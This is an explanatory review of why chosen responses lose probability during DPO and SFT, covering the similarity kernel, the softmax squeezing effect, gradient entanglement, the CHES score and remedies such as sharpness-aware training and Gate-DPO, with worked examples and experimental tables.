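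Shuffled words likely lose probability because training raises the logits of ordinary English continuations in many contexts, which makes the odd next words of a shuffled string less probable by comparison. Ren and Sutherland expected shuffled words to have a very small kernel with the chosen response, which would leave these words only losing probability. But every change in the formula passes through the kernel, so the probability of a response with a kernel of zero would not change at all. Ren and Sutherland's own estimates also show a large negative influence on shuffled words, especially late in training.

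Changing the training target gives stronger evidence that the lift comes from similarity. In the usual runs on the Helpful and Harmless data, rephrases of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than the model's original answer, while rephrases of the rejected response fell about as fast as that answer. The pattern reversed when the researchers trained Pythia-1.4B on the rejected responses instead, which a general drift in the model would not produce.

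Similarity in this sense differs from similarity of meaning. Training on ChatGPT's rephrase of a response raised the probability of other ChatGPT text more than that of the original response. Rephrases that kept the format also tended to be more likely than those that kept the meaning, which Ren and Sutherland take as a sign that SFT may depend more on format than on content.

### Answers borrowed from other questions

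Throughout SFT, the model assigns a rising probability to the chosen answer from a different training prompt, even though it never sees the two paired. Training raises that answer's probability given its own prompt, and part of the increase carries over to other prompts through the kernel. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuning strengthens some kinds of hallucination, where the model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

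Their experiment measured probabilities rather than how often the model made false statements. The average log-probability of these misplaced answers stayed below −100, so a model would almost never reproduce a whole answer. It is more plausible that a model would borrow a phrase or a single fact, and later experiments observed this directly.

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind added one odd text to 20 to 40 training batches. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model became more likely to call sand, skin and polluted water vermilion. The effect appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, mostly when the model had given the keyword a probability below one in a thousand before training on the text. It was much weaker when the prompt was about a different theme, such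 as jobs or countries.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of 10,000 invented places, varying how closely the places' names resembled real ones. They then tested whether the model still answered questions it had previously got right. Accuracy on those questions fell by 10.3 percentage points from its peak when the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when they were random identifiers. Two other kinds of name produced intermediate drops, with the larger drop for the kind that the model had represented as more similar to real cities before fine-tuning. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points for city-like names and by at most 4 for random identifiers.

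Kaplan and colleagues explain the damage with a simple model of memory. In it, the effect of learning one fact on another is an error term multiplied by the overlap between the two subjects' representations, which has the same structure as the residual multiplied by the kernel. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes a language model place Milan there too, the model is using the answer to one question for another. The results therefore support the hallucination hypothesis for similar questions, but give less reason to expect much of this effect between unrelated ones. They concern SFT, so they don't show that DPO has the same effect.

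### What the pushes explain under DPO

Under DPO, the relative speeds at which the tracked responses lose probability match the two pushes. DPO pushes the chosen response up directly and its rephrases up more weakly, through the kernel, so the rephrases fall faster. It pushes the rejected response down directly, and that response falls faster than its own rephrases. ChatGPT wrote the rephrases of both responses, so authorship can't explain why those of the chosen response fall more slowly than those of the rejected one.

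This ordering appeared across the tested models and on both datasets. It means that DPO separates rewordings the model was not trained on, as well as the two responses in the training pair. The effect is limited, however, because both groups of rewordings lose probability, and one improves only relative to the other.

The similarity kernel explains the order of the curves better than it explains why they all fall. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the kernel should weaken the downward push on other responses too much to cause such fast declines, and that the two pushes alone can't explain them. When SFT and DPO used similar settings, the responses fell much faster after the switch to DPO, while the text made of the model's most likely next tokens gained probability.

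### Does the kernel stay stable?

The formula describes one training step, but the curves show the combined effect of thousands. To connect them, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on all others stays fairly stable during training. The kernel may grow or shrink, as long as the examples with relatively strong influence continue to have it. This assumption is weaker than the common one of "lazy" training, in which the kernel hardly changes.

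In an experiment on MNIST, the kernel was computed directly for 200 images over 1,000 epochs. It was erratic for about the first 30 epochs. After that, its size still changed a lot, but the ranking of influences between digits was fairly stable. The ranking changed least late in training, the phase that most resembles fine-tuning.

The same computation required too much compute for language models. The researchers instead divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel. This bound was fairly stable during both SFT and DPO, but the kernel itself could still have changed. The bound is also calculated from the same changes in probability that the kernel is supposed to explain.

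Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, later estimated the kernel itself in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the initial kernel and the kernel after each of ten epochs was mostly above 0.99, and about 0.985 when they updated all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results suggest that the kernel changes little during fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Two kernels whose entries all average 1 and vary independently by about 0.1 also have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even though the rankings of their entries are unrelated.

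The evidence for DPO is more indirect. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* reports that updates at successive DPO checkpoints kept pointing towards the final model's outputs, which suggests a steady direction of training. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) assume a fixed kernel and derive that a small share of the pairs should come to dominate the update. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This result supports the fixed-kernel approximation, but the weight $1-\sigma(m)$ would favour hard pairs even if the kernel changed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) enforces stability by adding a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values.

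*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the assumption that one example's influence on another stays stable during training. In the paper, a small network learned the features of animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt once it began to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the reversal. Influence also changed abruptly in language models as they acquired new abilities. Lee and colleagues did not study preference optimisation, which starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. The assumption is most doubtful where fine-tuning teaches a new distinction instead of adjusting the use of old ones.

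### What the small models leave open

The largest model in the probing experiment had 2.8 billion parameters, and the DPO runs repeated the same 5,000 pairs up to about eight times. A larger model might separate meaning from style better, which would change how far each push spreads. The repetition might also exaggerate the late declines. Tajwar and colleagues found that chosen responses became more likely when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In Ren and Sutherland's runs on the same dataset, chosen responses ended up less likely. The formula allows both outcomes because the sign of the change depends on the balance between the two sums.

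The curves are averages over 500 prompts, so they don't show how often the probability of an individual rephrase moves the wrong way. They also don't cover on-policy DPO, where the training responses change from one round to the next, so they are hard to track with a fixed set of probes. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter and so change which examples count as similar.

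## Why can pushing one response down concentrate probability on another?

Ren and Sutherland attribute the fast fall in the tracked responses' probabilities during DPO to the squeezing effect, in which a negative gradient on an unlikely output moves probability to the output that was already most likely. The effect comes from the softmax function and appears even in a classifier with a single trainable layer.

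### Pushing down one of four tokens

Suppose that a model's next token can only be A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A negative gradient on token $y$ with step size $s$ changes the logit of each token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,\big(\pi_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the pushed token and 0 for the others. The pushed token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. With $s=1$, pushing down D lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises those of A, B and C by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09.

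Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products. For A, the product is $0.70 \times e^{0.70} = 1.41$ and the sum is 1.76, so the new probability is about 0.80.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
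| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D raises only A's probability. B and C lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more. D started with a probability of only 0.01, so more than nine-tenths of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not the target. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the others.

The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for this. An update can lower a token's probability either by reducing its logit or by increasing the sum that the softmax divides by. Raising the logit of the most likely token increases that sum fastest.

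Repeating the push strengthens the effect. After three pushes on D, A has a probability of 0.95 and D has 0.00006. Each further step widens the gap between their logits by almost 2, and in DPO only the shrinking weight on the pair slows this down.

### What Ren and Sutherland prove

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any starting distribution and step size, pushing one token down lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The proofs cover a single prediction with a fixed hidden embedding, where training changes only the output layer. They also write in their summary that the lost probability goes "largely" to the most likely token, but the proof doesn't establish this. For example, if 50 tokens start out equally likely and one is pushed down, the other 49 gain equal shares.

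They describe three other patterns as trends. Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, a more peaked distribution produces more squeezing, and so does a push on a less likely token. A formula for small steps shows where these trends come from. For any token other than the pushed one,

$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx s\,\Big(\pi_i - \Big[\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_y\Big]\Big).$$

A token gains only if its probability is above the threshold in square brackets. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.538. Pushing down D sets the threshold at 0.528, so only A gains. Pushing down A makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains. The threshold rises with the sum of squares, which is larger when the distribution is more peaked, and it also rises as the pushed token becomes less likely. When the pushed token is sampled from the model itself, the threshold averages zero, which is one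 reason to expect less squeezing from on-policy pairs.

Ren and Sutherland simulated single updates with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability went to the other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely class gained a lot of probability, and even the other likely classes lost some. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, which suggests that the effect matters for language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens.

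### When the upward push cancels the squeeze

The four-token example leaves out half of DPO, which also pushes the chosen response up. Suppose that both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, with B chosen and D rejected, and that training can change each logit freely. The model makes one prediction, $\pi$, for both. Leaving aside their common factor, the residuals are $\pi - e_B$ and $\pi - e_D$, and DPO moves the logits by

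$$s\,\big[-(\pi - e_B) + (\pi - e_D)\big] = s\,(e_B - e_D).$$

The prediction cancels out, which removes the term that favoured the most likely token. B's logit rises by $s$, D's falls by $s$, and the others stay the same. With $s=1$, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003, so the probability of the chosen token, B, doubles while that of the most likely token, A, falls. The chosen token gains probability from any starting point because no other logit rises.

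Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts of the two responses differ, and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. To see what happens in longer responses, suppose the chosen response is "Boil the rice gently", the rejected one is "Boil the potatoes overnight", and each word is a token.

1. At "Boil" and "the", both responses have the same context and the same next token. The two pushes are equal and opposite, so nothing changes.
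2. After "Boil the", the responses diverge. As in the single-token case, "rice" gains and "potatoes" loses.
3. After "Boil the potatoes", DPO pushes down "overnight". The chosen response never reaches this context, so it provides no upward push to cancel the squeeze. If the model's favourite next word is "for", then "for" gains.
4. After "Boil the rice", DPO pushes up "gently", again with nothing to oppose it.

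If each context had its own free logits, the squeeze in step 3 would affect only what the model writes after "Boil the potatoes". The chosen response would become more likely, because both "rice" and "gently" would gain probability. Squeezing after the responses diverge can therefore lower the chosen response's probability only if different contexts share parameters, as they do in a real model. Raising the logit for "for" after "Boil the potatoes" also raises it after the similar context "Boil the rice", where "for" takes probability from "gently".

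Suppose both contexts have the four-token distribution above, with B as the chosen token and D as the rejected one. For small steps, the direct push raises B's log-probability by $1.14s$, and a push on D that carries over in full lowers it by $0.33s$, so four such pushes would outweigh the direct one. They could come from many positions in a long rejected response, but upward pushes from other positions in the chosen response also carry over, and these lower the favourite.

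SFT on the chosen responses can upset this balance by shrinking the residuals of the chosen tokens while leaving those of unlikely rejected tokens close to full size. Ren and Sutherland compared DPO after 0, 1 and 10 epochs of SFT, at the same learning rate, and found that the probabilities of responses fell faster after longer SFT. They attribute this to SFT making predictions more peaked and rejected responses less likely. Weaker upward pushes on the chosen tokens would have the same effect, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

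When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" became less likely. Squeezing in the output layer also can't explain this result. Both responses were single tokens after the same prompt, so changes to the output layer alone would have made "Yes" more likely. The fall must have involved changes to the hidden embedding, which affects every token's logit.

### Evidence from the most likely tokens

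If squeezing occurs in language models, the most likely next tokens should gain probability while the tracked responses lose it. To check this, Ren and Sutherland gave the model each chosen response one token at a time and summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90. For a 200-token response, the change under DPO would mean that the top token's geometric mean probability across positions rose from 57% to 73%.

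Wherever the chosen token was also the model's most probable token, its log-probability counted towards both totals. The chosen responses therefore probably lost most of their probability at positions where another token was more probable, as expected from squeezing.

The model predicts each top token from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from earlier top tokens, so the top tokens together don't form a response that the model would write. The top token can also change during training, so the rise in its probability shows that predictions became sharper but doesn't show that the tokens that were originally most likely gained probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that sharper predictions make repeated phrases more likely in generated text.

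Negative gradients have also sharpened predictions outside DPO. Ren and Sutherland cite work on machine translation by Choshen and colleagues, who shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. Poor translations then produced a negative gradient, and the model's distribution became more peaked.

### Training on the rejected responses first

If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. They gave one copy of the model two epochs of SFT on the chosen responses and the other copy two epochs on both the chosen and rejected responses, then trained both with identical DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the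 model trained on both responses before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Training on the rejected responses made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected from imitating answers that people disliked, but better after DPO. The log-probabilities also changed as predicted. Those of the tracked responses fell more slowly, and the total for the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than in the ordinary run.

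This is the most direct evidence that squeezing harms a model, but the intervention changed more than the probability of the rejected responses. The extended SFT stage used twice as many examples and gave DPO a different reference model. Ren and Sutherland also excluded degenerate answers from the comparison, although squeezing should make these failures more common. The sampling error on 1,000 comparisons is about 0.016, so Claude's result after two epochs is consistent with no difference, but both judges' results after four epochs show a difference well beyond sampling error.

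Training on both responses before DPO was less successful in a later test on a smaller model. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, which used Pythia-410M and the same dataset, the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 12.2 during DPO, compared with 11.9 when ordinary SFT came first. The log-probability of unrelated text fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. Making the rejected responses more likely before DPO can therefore reduce the probability lost on unrelated text without preventing likelihood displacement.

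### Sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, link squeezing to the curvature of the loss. They use the same simplified setting as Ren and Sutherland, with a fixed hidden embedding and a trainable output layer. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is the matrix

$$H = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top.$$

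A small upward push on a token multiplies the residual by approximately $I - sH$, so the residual shrinks fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. A negative gradient, which pushes the token down, changes the multiplier to $I + sH$, so the residual grows fastest in those same directions. Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of squeezing.

The proposed remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method for finding parameters around which the loss is fairly flat. SAM moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This adds a term in $H^2$ to the update. With the right sign for $\rho$, the term opposes the growth of the residual.

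Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the favourite token then gains no more than it would under ordinary gradient descent. They also prove that the rejected token falls no faster, but this proof requires all the remaining tokens together to be less likely than the rejected token. If the rejected token has a probability of 1%, for example, the tokens other than it and the favourite must total less than 1%. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when the rejected token is very unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. The four-token example doesn't meet it, because B and C together have 29%. The analysis also treats upward and downward pushes separately, so it doesn't cover how they cancel in a shared context.

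In a toy test with three classes, the researchers trained a classifier on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then applied a negative gradient to class 1. Under ordinary gradient descent, classes 1 and 2 lost probability and class 0 gained it. SAM weakened this shift when $\rho$ had the sign that the theory recommends and strengthened it when $\rho$ had the opposite sign. SAM also worked in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Chosen responses became more likely than under ordinary training, rejected responses lost probability more slowly, and the most likely responses stopped gaining probability.

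In larger experiments, Luo and colleagues applied the perturbation only to the output layer, which added 2–3% to the training time of Pythia-2.8B. All scores below are win rates according to a judge model.

| Model and test | Compared with | DPO | DPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, Helpful and Harmless | SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B, Helpful and Harmless | chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
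| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries | SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries | chosen responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | benchmark's baseline | 19.0% | 23.1% |

The gains depend on choosing $\rho$ well. Of the four values Luo and colleagues report for Pythia-2.8B, only $10^{-4}$ improved all four scores. At $10^{-3}$, the win rate against the chosen summaries fell to 29.9%.

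They also trained Gemma-2B-IT on its own responses to harmful requests. On test prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. These percentages match 47, 46 and 49 refusals out of 65, so the differences could be due to chance.

The higher win rates could have come from something other than reduced squeezing. SAM improves many supervised models that have no negative gradient, and Luo and colleagues found that it led Mistral-7B to a flatter solution, which many researchers associate with better generalisation. The sign test in the toy model is better evidence for the mechanism because it tests a prediction specific to the theory. Squeezing is one possible cause of likelihood displacement, although Luo and colleagues treat the two as the same phenomenon. The "Yes" and "No" experiment shows that chosen responses can also lose probability in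 other ways.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Gate-DPO, the method proposed in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, acts on the negative gradient itself. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(p - \tau)\big).$$

Here $p$ measures how likely the rejected response currently is, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the gate closes as $p$ falls past it. In one version, $p$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. The push then has 92% of its usual strength when $p$ is 0.15, half when it is 0.10, and 8% when it is 0.05. These figures exclude any change in the weight on the pair. In the other version, $p$ is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau = 0.005$, so the gate never falls below 44%.

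The main comparison used Pythia-410M and about 5,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. The table gives the average change in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

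Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85 while everything else in the table fell, the same pattern Ren and Sutherland found. With either gate, the chosen responses became more likely, and the log-probability of unrelated text fell much less. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, because plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by only 4.84 in a separate test of different thresholds with the same model, dataset and amount of training.

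The gate made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Plain DPO's effect on these responses varied widely. On the Helpful and Harmless data, it lowered them by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised them by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine how far the chosen responses fall.

There is only weak evidence that Gate-DPO improves the model's answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged which of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer, and the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time across 32 comparisons. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, and the results aren't independent because the comparisons shared prompts and baseline models. Answers from both the gated and ungated models often contained repetition loops.

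The changes in probability also don't isolate the effect of squeezing, because the gate could make the chosen response more likely in two ways. It weakens the downward push, and it slows the growth of the margin in the loss. Slower growth keeps the weight on the pair larger for longer, so the chosen response gets a stronger upward push than it would under DPO.

Part of the improvement also comes from a smaller gap between the responses. Plain DPO widened the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by 14.45, while IPO and the geometric-mean gate each widened it by 8.48. IPO has no gate, but it avoided most of the fall in the chosen responses by aiming for a finite gap. At the same gap, the gate left the log-probability of chosen responses 2.1 higher than IPO did, and that of unrelated text 6.4 higher. This comparison gives a fairer estimate of what the gate adds than the one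 with plain DPO, and it suggests that weakening the push on unlikely responses mainly protects text outside the pair.

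## Why does the chosen response fall when it resembles the rejected one?

When the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses depend on the model's parameters in similar ways, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this effect gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024).

### How the two gradients interact

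As before, $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. One DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C(g_c - g_r)$, where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. If the step is small, each response's log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big).$$

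The squared norm of a response's gradient measures how much a gradient step on that response changes its own log-probability, and the inner product of the two gradients measures how much the step changes the other response's log-probability. The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $C\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative.

Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 16 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 6. The changes are then proportional to $4 - 6 = -2$ and $6 - 16 = -10$. Both responses become less likely while the gap between them grows by 8. With an inner product of 3, the changes would be $+1$ and $-13$, and the responses would separate as intended. There are three possible outcomes:

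| Inner product of the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | rises | falls |
| Larger than the chosen response's squared norm only | falls | falls |
| Larger than the rejected response's squared norm only | rises | rises |

The inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients can't be larger than both squared norms, so a single small step never lowers the chosen response's probability while raising the rejected one's.

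To first order, the chosen response falls only if the cosine similarity of the gradients exceeds $\|g_c\|/\|g_r\|$. Cosine similarity is at most 1, so the rejected response must have the larger gradient. If the norms are equal, the chosen response can't fall to first order, even when the gradients point in almost the same direction. In the example, the cosine similarity is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.5, so the chosen response falls. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger. In many pipelines, a likely cause is SFT, which shrinks the residuals of the chosen tokens. A rejected response that is longer than the chosen one could also have a larger gradient, since its gradient sums over more tokens.

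The formula also helps explain why related losses behave differently. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Under DPO, both log-probabilities tended to fall on held-out pairs, and they rose and fell together from step to step. Losses that add an SFT term for the chosen response consistently raised its probability, as expected, because that term contributes a positive multiple of $\|g_c\|^2$. SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length, so a long rejected response has less effect on the update. If the rejected response in the example were twice as long as the chosen one, SimPO would make the chosen response more likely. In the experiment, however, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses under SimPO too.

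### What shared words do

Yuan and colleagues calculate the change at each position for two answers that differ in one word, "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". They use a simplified model in which a push on a word in one answer carries over in full to the same position in the other.

At the first word, "Positive" gains probability and "Negative" loses it. Every later word appears in both answers, so DPO pushes its probability up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". If the word is less likely in the rejected answer, its residual is larger there, so the downward push is stronger and the word loses probability in the chosen answer too. If the answers also shared words before the difference, the pushes on those words would cancel, as in the rice example.

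Suppose each shared word has a probability of 90% in the chosen answer and 60% in the rejected one, with a single alternative word taking the rest. For each unit of step size, the chosen answer's term raises the shared word's logit by 0.1 and the rejected answer's term lowers it by 0.4. Together, these changes lower the word's log-probability in the chosen answer by 0.06. If "Positive" starts at 50% and "Negative" at 40%, the log-probability of "Positive" rises by 0.9 per unit of step size. Fifteen shared words would cancel that gain, and more than fifteen would make the whole chosen answer less likely.

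To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with answers of different lengths. The chosen answer became more likely only when the answers were single words. It became less likely when both answers shared a short ending, and its probability fell further when the ending was longer. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers was negative for single words and increased with the length of the ending. Within longer answers, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were often closely aligned.

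The threshold predicted the results less accurately. In the datasets with shared endings, the measured inner products were small enough that the probabilities of the chosen answers should have risen, but they fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. Training on other pairs may also have contributed, because the formula covers one pair at a time and each answer in this dataset is chosen for some tweets and rejected for others. The experiment therefore supports the link between similarity and displacement better than it supports the exact threshold.

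### Similarity in the output layer

Razin and colleagues calculate the same inner product for a simplified language model. They treat every hidden embedding as a parameter that training changes directly, an assumption known as the unconstrained features model. Different contexts then affect one another only through the output matrix. Razin and colleagues also assume very small steps and describe the rate of change at one moment of training.

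A token's row in the output matrix is called its unembedding. For a single pair of one-token responses, let $W_c$ and $W_r$ be the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ their probabilities, and $h$ the hidden embedding. Let $\bar W$ be the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The chosen token's log-probability then changes at the rate

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[(1 - \pi_c + \pi_r)\,\|h\|^2 + \langle W_c - \bar W,\; W_c - W_r \rangle\Big].$$

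The first term comes from changes to the output matrix and is never negative, so the chosen token can't lose probability when the hidden embedding is fixed. The second term comes from the hidden embedding moving in the direction $W_c - W_r$, which can make the chosen token less likely.

Suppose "good" is chosen over "great", and the only other word is "bad". Along one direction of the embedding space, their unembeddings are 1 for "good", 2 for "great" and −1 for "bad". DPO moves the hidden embedding along $W_c - W_r = 1 - 2 = -1$, away from both positive words. If their probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, a small movement has these effects:

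| Word | Unembedding | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (chosen) | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| great (rejected) | 2 | −2 | −1.1 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | +1.9 |

The chosen word, "good", loses a little probability, the rejected word loses more, and the word with the opposite meaning gains. The table leaves out the output matrix, which raises the probability of "good", so "good" becomes less likely overall only if the hidden embedding has the larger effect.

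Razin and colleagues identify two quantities that drive the fall. One is the inner product $\langle W_c, W_r\rangle$, which is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The other measures how well the unembeddings of other tokens align with $W_c - W_r$, giving more weight to likely tokens. A second theorem shows that this alignment also determines which of the other tokens gain the most probability. Unembeddings often reflect meaning, so subtracting two similar ones can leave a direction unrelated or even opposed to the chosen token's meaning. This may explain why training models to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

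### Longer responses and the CHES score

When responses have several tokens, the hidden embeddings at different positions also interact. Let $h^c_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th chosen token, and $h^r_k$ the corresponding one for the rejected response. The bracket in the rate of change then includes

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^{+}_{kk'}\,\langle h^c_k, h^c_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^{-}_{kk'}\,\langle h^c_k, h^r_{k'}\rangle.$$

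Each coefficient is the inner product of the residuals at two positions and lies between −2 and 2. A positive coefficient means the model makes similar errors at both positions, such as giving the same next word too little probability. The first sum contains the effects of the chosen tokens on one another, and the second contains the effects of the rejected tokens on the chosen ones. Both sums combine the residuals and the embedding part of the kernel from Ren and Sutherland's framework, added up over every pair of positions.

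In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, most coefficients were positive. They set all of them to 1, reversed the sign so that higher values predict a larger fall, and obtained the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^c_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^r_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^c_k \Big\|^2.$$

The inner product is larger when the two responses have similar hidden embeddings. Subtracting the squared norm compares this similarity with the chosen response's similarity to itself. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response to fall, but uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. Computing it before training takes little compute because it needs only a forward pass through the model.

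CHES also depends on response length. If both responses have the same summed embedding, the score is zero. If the rejected sum points in the same direction but has twice the magnitude, the score rises to $\|\sum_k h^c_k\|^2$, although the direction is no more similar. In practice, most embeddings are somewhat aligned. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive. Pairs with high scores therefore often had a longer rejected response, and pairs with low scores a longer chosen one. Razin and colleagues also defined a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them, and used it to filter safety training data.

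### Testing the score

Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model and dataset, they selected five subsets of 512 pairs, with the lowest scores, scores around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained the model with DPO on each subset separately and measured the average change in the chosen responses' log-probabilities.

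On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model. Chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones. A random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of putting five subsets in the right order. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

The researchers repeated the test with two other measures of similarity: normalised edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. The chosen responses gained probability at almost every percentile of these rankings, and the few falls were small.

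The test shows that CHES can identify pairs that cause displacement, but it doesn't establish that similarity is the reason. The test used the version of the score that depends on length, and didn't compare it with the difference in length between the two responses. A longer rejected response contributes more downward pushes, so part of the score's success may come from length.

### How the earlier explanations fit

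Earlier papers attributed the fall to limited model capacity, large numbers of prompts or tokens, and prior SFT. The "Yes" and "No" experiment showed that it can happen without any of these, but most of them can still make it larger by changing the gradients. For example, extra tokens create more places where the two responses can interact.

Edit distance may fail as a general predictor because it ignores where the shared words are. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, shared words before the point where the responses differ have no effect, while shared words after it lower the chosen response's probability.

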